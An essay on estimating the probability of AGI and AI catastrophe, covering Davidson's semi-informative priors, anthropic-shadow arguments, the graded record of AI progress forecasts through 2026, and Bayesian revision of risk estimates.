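He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and settles on a starting probability of 1 in 300, with anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 as reasonable. With one virtual success, a starting probability of 1 in N, and n years of failure so far, the chance of AGI in the next m years is m/(N + n + m − 1). After 64 years of failure, the chance for the 16 years to 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's rule gives 20% for the same period.

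The lower first-trial probability also makes the start date much less important. Under Laplace's rule, moving the start from 1800 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7% to 43%. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC lowers the chance to 0.22%, but that treats a Bronze Age year as just as likely to produce AGI as a year in the computer age. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the same start gives 3.1%. Most of the uncertainty now comes from the first-trial probability. At 1 in 1,000, the chance by 2036 is 1.5%, and at 1 in 50 it is 12%.

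Davidson's estimates rise when a trial is defined as a 1% increase in total research effort or in the computing power behind the largest AI system, because both were growing fast enough to fit many trials into a few years. The first definition gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and the second gives 15%. After combining the three kinds of trial and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. If nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025, his estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%.

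Davidson deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems can do, because he wanted a starting point to which a forecaster could add it. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the time were so far from AGI. It could make them too low for a forecaster looking at much better systems.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the approach useless, arguing that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. A constant yearly chance is also unrealistic, because research builds on earlier research. Davidson tested this by modelling AGI as a series of steps that researchers must finish in order. The chance was much lower in the early years, but after a few decades it came within a factor of two of the chance in his main model. This test addresses the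 objection to a constant chance better than the objection to the first-trial probability, which remains a guess.

He also considers whether his method would give too much credence to any wild idea, such as finding the philosopher's stone. He replies that the inputs would differ because alchemists started much earlier, no serious scientific field is now trying to make the stone, and the stone is much more likely to be impossible.

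Davidson's most useful result is that decades of failure to build AGI can't by themselves push the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5%. Anyone whose estimate was well below that must have believed, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. They might have had good reasons for that belief, but those reasons had to come from something other than the failures.

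### Zero and one in a million

No evidence can change a prior of exactly zero, because the odds are then 0 and multiplying 0 by any likelihood ratio gives 0. Someone who gave AGI no chance at all would have to keep denying that it existed even after interacting with one. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. The rule makes an exception for logical contradictions, but an AI catastrophe is not logically impossible.

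People who suspect that an event is impossible can express that doubt without giving the event a probability of zero. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI was impossible and otherwise shared Davidson's main assumptions. By 2020, the years of failure would have raised the 20% to only 23%. This person has strong doubts but would still drop them after seeing an AGI.

Only strong evidence can raise a prior of one in a million substantially. Raising it to 1% takes a likelihood ratio of about 10,000, and raising it to 50% takes a ratio of about a million. Six independent findings, each with a ratio of 10 like the eye feature in Marfan syndrome, would be enough to reach 50%, but six impressive demonstrations of one AI system are not independent.

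The reliability of the evidence also limits how far it can raise the probability. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing the same report when the hypothesis is false, because of a mistake or a hoax, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1,000. A person who started at one in a million would then reach 0.1% at most. That is reasonable if the one in a million was well founded, but if it just meant "very unlikely", the person will go on dismissing good evidence for a long time.

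### Why a clean record may be weak evidence

Nobody can find a past extinction of their own species, because no one would have survived to look for it. Every living observer sees a record without one whether the danger was small or large, so the record seems to be weak evidence of safety. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that people who rely on observed frequencies will systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that destroy observers.

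Thomas (2024) reconstructs one of their examples in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Suppose a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and each eruption has a 90% chance of ending life. In each period, there is then a 50% chance that no eruption occurs and a 5% chance that one occurs and life survives it. Survivors would therefore see eruptions in 5 out of every 55 periods, or 1 in 11. If they took that frequency as the true rate, they would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

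Thomas thinks this overlooks how unlikely survival would be at the higher rate. A record of 110 periods with ten eruptions, none of them fatal, is more than a billion billion times as probable if the true rate is 1 in 11 as it is if the true rate is 1 in 2. So the observer should trust the observed frequency. Thomas also imagines a Martian, in no danger from the volcano, studying the same record. Unlike the Earthling, the Martian could have discovered a fatal eruption, but they have the same evidence about the volcano and should reach the same estimate.

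The disagreement is about whether people should take their own existence as given before they look at the record. Thomas compares two studies of people on a Mediterranean diet. In the first, the researcher seeks out centenarians, so their long lives aren't evidence about the diet. In the second, the researcher picks young people and all of them reach 100, which is good evidence for the diet. Thomas thinks human survival is more like the second study. His argument assumes that ordinary reasoning about chance still works when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist, and he admits that this is disputable.

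Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much their limits on natural extinction would change if they took human existence as given. They assumed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone could study the record. If that step happened by chance at a constant rate, the limits rose by less than a factor of two, however slow the step was. They rose so little because, with a high extinction rate, the few species that produced scientists would mostly have done so early and would see a short history behind them. The record becomes worthless only if the step always takes a fixed time, nearly as long as humans have existed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, and Thomas thinks even the correction of less than a factor of two is a mistake.

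For AI, the survivor problem matters much less than the choice of start date, which changed the answer 20,000-fold. The problem hardly applies to a catastrophe defined as killing at least 10% of people, because up to 90% could survive to record it. AI's record is weak evidence mainly because it is short and comes mostly from systems that couldn't have caused a catastrophe.

### Who has to justify a tiny number

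People often say that without evidence of an AI catastrophe, the prior should be tiny. One argument is that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the extraordinary claim. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses the example of an 80% forecast that aliens will land within ten years, which nobody would take seriously without seeing the evidence. There is also a good statistical reason to distrust larger priors, since someone who gave each of a thousand unprecedented disasters a 1% chance per decade would expect ten of them every decade. Davidson's upper limit from the technologies of 2020 comes from a similar check on his own method.

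The opposing argument is that assigning a tiny probability is also a confident claim. titotal quotes a forum post about technology for deflecting asteroids, which someone could misuse to steer one into Earth. According to the post, the technology makes us safer only if the chance of misuse this century is below 1 in 10,000, and it would be overconfident to assume the chance is that low. titotal disagrees because very few people would want to kill billions, they would need dozens or hundreds of others to cooperate, and hitting Earth is harder than missing it.

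Doubt about one's own reasoning can also outweigh a small estimate. Suppose a forecaster's model gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is. The possibility of error alone contributes 1 in 10,000 to the total risk, a hundred times the model's figure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that errors of this kind often dominate when the probability is low and the stakes are high. The 1% risk if the model is wrong is also a guess, so this is a better argument against extreme confidence than for any particular number.

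The burden of proof determines who has to argue, but it doesn't supply a probability. Someone can reject the 80% estimate for aliens without accepting one in a billion. titotal's small number for asteroids is convincing because it is based on obstacles that anyone can check. A forecaster who gives AI catastrophe one chance in a million needs to identify similar obstacles. The lack of a past AI catastrophe is not such an obstacle, because for nearly all of history there was no AI that could have caused one.

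## Checking past forecasts of AI progress against what happened

Unlike Davidson's imaginary forecaster, who spent the years after 1956 in isolation, real forecasters could watch AI systems improve. Over the past decade, many of them gave dates or probabilities for particular achievements, and enough of those forecasts can now be checked to show how accurate they were. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and their largest errors were about mathematics. They also expected a few things too soon, including robots that fold laundry.

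### Go and the 2016 survey

In 1997, shortly after a computer beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for one to beat humans at the board game Go. In 2014, when Wired asked Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs of the time, he reluctantly guessed ten years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, about two years after Coulom's guess.

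*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers a few weeks after that match. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by about 2034, a machine would win at Go after training on no more games than a top human player has played. AlphaGo had played many millions of games against itself, so its victory didn't show whether this forecast was right.

Some of the survey's other milestones are easier to check.

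| Milestone | Year the forecast reached 50% | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store worker | 2022 | Robots still couldn't in 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could in 2021 |
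| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 could in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored them in 2025 |

Judging these outcomes takes some interpretation, since Pluribus, for example, never played in the World Series of Poker. The poker forecast was about right, and AI could write the programs and the essay about three years sooner than expected. Those errors are small for forecasts of five to ten years, but the Putnam forecast was off by a quarter of a century.

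The survey's most quoted question was about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the combined forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2061. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, the date had moved by only one year, to 2060. In the next survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date jumped to 2047 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

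The researchers don't seem to have worked out that date from their views on particular tasks. Forecasts for the 32 tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than humans, which sounds like nearly the same event. The answer was 2116. If machines reach that point in the 2040s, one forecast will look accurate and the other will be about seventy years out, although both came from the same survey.

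### Benchmark scores and the 2022 tournament

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI systems, make forecasts easier to grade because the outcome is a number. In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt began commissioning forecasts through a platform called Hypermind. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests. The forecasters expected the best system to score 12.7% by the middle of 2022. By then a new Google model, Minerva, had just raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%.

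The forecasting tool may have made the miss look worse than it was. In the discussion of *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's review of that first round, readers noted that Hypermind had limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. One of them had written at the time, "Why is the max SD so low???" (SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread.) That reader thought a wider range might have brought the outcome on another benchmark, MMLU, within their 90% interval. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

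Some forecasters learned from the first round and did better the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) graded forecasts for June 2023, including his own. The best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly lower than he had expected, and the best MMLU score was slightly higher. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low.

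Even a test score can depend on which tools the rules allow. One reader told Steinhardt that a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code had reached 84.3% on MATH by August 2023. Another replied that the question had always excluded calculators, because many contest problems become easy for anyone who can try a thousand answers by computer.

The largest graded set of forecasts comes from the 2022 tournament on existential risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament's 169 participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI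 questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. On each question, the experts' probability was between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. Those ratios multiply to about 65, but the evidence that the experts understood AI progress better is much weaker than 65 to 1 because the outcomes were not independent. Improvements in large language models drove all four, so a single correct hunch about those models would have helped on every question.

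The experts may also have had more recent information. The superforecasters' first forecasts, in about July 2022, gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva had just scored 50.3%, and Steinhardt suspects that the experts were more likely to have heard about it in time. One participant knew GPT-4's MMLU result months before the public did, and recused themselves from that question. In their final forecasts, the experts' median for the best MATH score in 2024 was 80%, and they gave a 5% chance of a score above 95%. Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question on the same benchmark, *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

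The low forecasts also reflected an expectation that spending on training would grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the participants' forecasts with estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch estimated that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 34% to 91% a year, while superforecasters expected 6% to 11% and experts 6% to 20%. At 11% a year, spending takes more than six years to double, but at 91% it takes about thirteen months. Some participants argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for years and that large companies were cutting back. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Anyone who expected spending to level off had a sensible reason to expect test scores to level off too.

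### A famous problem in mathematics

In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked researchers when AI would be able to solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, if it chose to. The combined forecast reached 50% after 27 years, in about 2050, the longest wait for any of the survey's 39 tasks. The researchers expected AI to be able to wire a new house ten years earlier.

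AI Impacts ran the survey again the following year, and 1,580 researchers answered (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, dates this survey to December 2024 and puts the median forecast for solving an unsolved problem of this kind at about 2054, no closer than in the previous survey.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium problems. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof was found with the company's model Claude. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the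 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Todd had written in October that AI seemed to have solved another Millennium problem in September, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and that it had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems. Researchers had expected such an achievement to take about thirty years, and it took less than two.

A median of 2054 still leaves some probability for earlier years. If the yearly chance were constant and gave a 50% chance of the event within thirty years, it would be 2.3%, or about 4.5% over the first two years. Most of the researchers probably thought the event less likely than that in the first two years, so 4.5% is a generous estimate of their forecast. If they had given it 4.5%, they would have considered it improbable but not impossible, and a good forecaster should expect about one in twenty events with that probability to happen.

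A later and easier question drew higher forecasts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The wording about help matters because Alpöge described guiding the approach to the Riemann proof until Claude pulled ahead near the end, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes a panel of 339 experts, reports a median answer of 60%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports 30% for the bottom quarter of the experts and 81% for the top quarter. Spread evenly over fifteen years, those answers imply an annual chance of about 6% for the median expert, 2% for the bottom quarter and 10% for the top quarter. Even at the top quarter's 10%, it was unlikely to happen within about a year, as it did.

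Todd was on the same panel and had put the chance at 7% by December 2027. He explains that he expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, which AI was already getting better at, and problems that need a new idea. Many mathematicians would have found that distinction reasonable. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

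### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

By 2025 forecasters had seen several years of underestimates and could have corrected for them. But when Todd compared his own and other people's forecasts with what happened over the following eighteen months, most were still too low.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
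| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most other people's. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, is the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, judged by how long a skilled human would need. The Forecasting Research Institute began asking about it on 20 April 2026, when the record stood at 1.5 hours. Experts, superforecasters and the public all gave medians between 3 and 3.5 hours for the end of the year. METR added a preview of Anthropic's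 Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey had closed, and Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, so the forecasts were out of date almost as soon as people made them.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in a year and keeps doubling, it will reach 32% three years later, whereas adding two points a year gives only 10%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards.

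### What forecasters expected too soon

In the 2022 tournament, participants were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on both questions, the reverse of what happened with AI. One possible explanation is that specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which makes their judgment look better in fast-moving fields than in slow ones.

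Leaders of AI companies have mostly predicted progress sooner than it came. Todd thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and suggests that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker of prominent predictions, is harsher. As of September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and marked four as misses. The misses included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's from 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though Hinton added at the time that it might take ten. The one hit was a forecast of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The tracker marks a prediction that comes true a year late as wrong, whereas by Todd's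 rule of thumb it would be nearly right.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is probably the best-known aggressive forecast with enough detail to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, something they had expected within twelve months would take about eighteen. In July 2026 they revised the figure to about 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey also predicted too high a score for the end of the year, 88% against an actual 81%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario, reaching a yearly rate of about $20 billion instead of the predicted $18 billion.

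The accuracy of the time horizon forecast depends on which version is graded. The graph Lifland and Kokotajlo originally published contained an error, and progress has been 0.66 times as fast as it showed. Progress has been 1.04 times as fast as the curve their model should have produced.

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on GDP and employment by now. Todd, who agreed with them, finds no large effect on either.

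Simple rules also did surprisingly well in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants with two algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. On average, individual participants beat neither. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but not that it beat the trend algorithm. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and a forecast of no change is hard to beat on such questions. The no-change algorithm would have done terribly on MATH in 2021, when it would have predicted about 7%. Continuing a trend is a better idea, but as Todd found in early 2025, the forecaster still has to choose which years to extrapolate from.

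### How far hindsight picks the surprises

People remember the forecasts that went badly wrong, so a collection of famous misses is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Hut's forecast of a hundred years for Go, for example, is famous because it was wrong, and nobody knows how many people in 1997 gave shorter estimates that no newspaper printed.

Even a set of questions fixed in advance will produce some surprises. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers 38 independent questions, each with a 2.3% chance of an outcome as surprising as the Olympiad gold was to the superforecasters. The chance of at least one such surprise is 1 − 0.977^38, or about 59%. If the Olympiad had been the tournament's only surprise, it would have been very weak evidence that the superforecasters were poorly calibrated.

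The direction of the errors is harder to attribute to selection. On all four AI questions in the tournament's summary, both groups gave less than even odds to what happened, and scores came in higher than they expected. Steinhardt's forecasters made the same mistake on MATH a year earlier, and the panel made it on FrontierMath three years later. All of these questions were written before anyone knew the answers, as was the one that asked researchers about a Millennium problem by name. But the cases overlap heavily, because five of the questions that produced the largest errors (MATH, the Putnam, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems) are about mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer and developers can train a model on millions of attempts. The record shows that forecasters badly underestimated AI at mathematics, but it gives less reason to expect them to underestimate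 it at nursing or plumbing.

Test designers also influence the result. They usually choose problems that current systems fail but on which progress seems possible, so scores have plenty of room to rise. The task list from the expert surveys is a useful check because it includes physical jobs like laundry and wiring, and the forecasting errors there are more mixed.

The surveys could also have missed busy researchers at the leading labs, leaving forecasts from people less familiar with the newest systems. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most groups responded at similar rates, which makes this less likely. But the best-informed people within each group may still not have replied.

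### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range estimates to trust. If the people who forecast 2024 best had given similar answers about 2100, those answers would have deserved extra weight. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

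Sceptics therefore can't dismiss the worried participants as the tournament's poor forecasters, but the worried participants' accuracy isn't a reason to take their higher estimates more seriously either. Domain experts did better than superforecasters on the AI benchmarks and also gave higher risks of extinction from AI, but the two groups differ in many other ways, including why people joined them. Over all the questions, experts working within their own field and superforecasters had nearly identical accuracy.

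A real connection could still have escaped notice. The participants' scores were close together, with a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants. Luck also affects anyone's score on 38 questions, and luck weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores)

Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill. If the true correlation between skill and beliefs about risk were 0.3, and a quarter of the variation in scores came from skill, the observed correlation would be about 0.15. That is roughly the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant with 169 people, so a study of this size would find no significant correlation about half the time. The result is therefore good evidence against a strong connection, but a modest one could easily have gone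 undetected.

The scores also combine questions about AI with questions about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, so a participant could score well by expecting little change in nuclear arsenals despite badly misjudging language models. A correlation between beliefs about AI risk and accuracy on the AI questions alone would be more relevant, but it would rest on a handful of questions whose answers moved together.

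A forecaster's record on AI progress might reveal little about their judgment of its danger. Someone could predict every benchmark score to the nearest point and have no special insight into whether a system with those scores would harm anyone, and someone who missed every score could still be right about the harm. Missed forecasts of progress bear most directly on the probability that advanced AI arrives.

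Nor does the missing correlation make all the estimates equally good, because readers can still judge the reasons that participants gave for them.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, eight years after participants answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did, though most of them will still have expected otherwise.

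## Revising a risk estimate after progress that seemed nearly impossible

When something happens that a forecaster thought very unlikely, they can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to change their beliefs. To do so, they need at least one other hypothesis under which the event was more likely, and a rough estimate of how probable that hypothesis was beforehand.

### Two models of progress

Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in a model in which AI improves slowly, and 10% confident in one in which it improves fast. Some achievement, such as the proof of a famous conjecture, has a 2% chance of happening by a certain date under the slow model and a 50% chance under the fast one. The forecaster's overall probability for the achievement is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50%, or 6.8%.

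The prior odds on the fast model were 1 to 9. When the progress occurs, the likelihood ratio is 50/2, or 25, so the posterior odds are 25 to 9. The forecaster should now be about 74% confident in the fast model.

The effect on the risk depends on two more numbers. If catastrophe has a probability of 0.1% under the slow model and 5% under the fast one, then

risk before = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.6%

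risk after = 0.26 × 0.1% + 0.74 × 5% = 3.7%

That is a sixfold rise. But if catastrophe has a probability of 0.1% under both models, the risk estimate stays at 0.1%, however surprising the achievement was. Surprising progress changes the estimate only if the forecaster thinks catastrophe is more or less likely when progress is fast.

Evidence of fast progress alone also can't raise the risk estimate above 5%. A second, independent achievement with the same probabilities would make the forecaster 98.6% confident in the fast model, but would raise the risk estimate only to 4.9%. Raising it much further would require evidence about the danger itself.

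A forecaster who had given the fast model a 1 in 10,000 chance would raise that to about 1 in 400 after the first achievement, but their risk estimate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how people who weren't worried about AI often become much more worried after trying a new model such as GPT-4. He thinks this can make sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so much so soon, but it makes less sense if they had. In the example above, if the date had passed without the achievement, confidence in the fast model would have dropped to 5.4% and the risk to 0.36%. The two possible later estimates, weighted by their chances of 6.8% and 93.2%, average 0.6%, the forecaster's original estimate. A consistent forecaster's possible later estimates always average out to the current one in this way, so someone who is sure that next year's models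 will make them more worried should be more worried already.

### What 65 to 1 is evidence for

If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament were independent, the domain experts' forecasts implied a 0.2% chance of all four and the superforecasters' implied a 0.003% chance, a ratio of about 65 to 1. A reader who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress would now be 98.5% confident that the experts had it.

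But better language models drove all four outcomes. In the extreme case, any AI good enough for the Mathematical Olympiad gold would be certain to reach the other three scores too. The chance of all four outcomes would then equal the chance of the gold, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. The ratio would be only 3.7 to 1, and the reader would be 79% confident in the experts. The right ratio is probably between that and the ratio for four independent outcomes. If the four outcomes carried as much information as two independent ones of average strength, the ratio would be about 8 to 1, and the reader's confidence 89%.

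Applying the same ratio to the groups' estimates of risk would be a mistake, because each estimate combines a view of how fast AI will improve with a view of how dangerous it will then be, and the four outcomes tested only the first. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert in the tournament put the probability of AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. Weighting those figures 65 to 1 gives almost 12%, but the four outcomes are no evidence against combining the experts' view of progress with the superforecasters' view of danger.

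People who know a lot about machine learning may not have thought much about its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned. The survey alone can't show whether learning about AI safety makes people worry or worried people are more likely to learn about it.

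### When the argument for a tiny number is wrong

The forecaster who gave the fast model 1 chance in 10,000 presumably had an argument for doing so. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a probability derived from an argument holds only if the argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

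Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. The reader also thinks that if the argument is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million. The reader's estimate should therefore be about a thousand times the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

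Most arguments have more than a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that papers in top journals do, and many flawed papers never get retracted. They also estimate from several studies that hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time when they give a drug, even though lives depend on it. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

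A case from particle physics is closer to the problem of AI. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists calculated that the chance of it producing a particle that could destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the physicists had overlooked the survivor problem. The flaw did no harm, because their corrected limit was lower, at one in a trillion.

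*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that a black hole made there would cause a disaster. The theory may imply a probability that low, but nobody can be nearly that sure the theory is correct.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, a mistake could just as easily make an estimate too high as too low. If a sound argument gives 10%, a small chance of error hardly changes the estimate. But if it gives one in a billion, almost any other answer would be higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. By the same logic, doubt should lower an estimate of 99.9%.

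They also apply the point to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million.

Someone might put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at one in a million because they think AGI is almost certainly centuries away. If there's a 10% chance that their argument is flawed, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is about 0.5%, or 5,000 times their original estimate. The record of AI forecasts is a reason to take a 10% chance of error seriously.

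The 5% is only a guess, though. A sceptic can depend less on any one argument by having a second, independent one. Suppose they also think that killing most of humanity would be extremely hard even for a very capable AI, and that this argument, like the first, has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that both are wrong is then 1%, and a 5% chance of catastrophe in that case adds 0.05 percentage points to their estimate.

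### Twenty-two people and their cruxes

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran the adversarial collaboration that produced the 20% and 0.12% estimates. They asked people who disagreed about AI risk to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to give more than 10%. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

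Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They debated on a forum and held about 35 moderated one-to-one calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. Most of the sceptics also questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments well. The sceptics' median risk estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

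Even that small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had reacted to AI more strongly than they'd expected.

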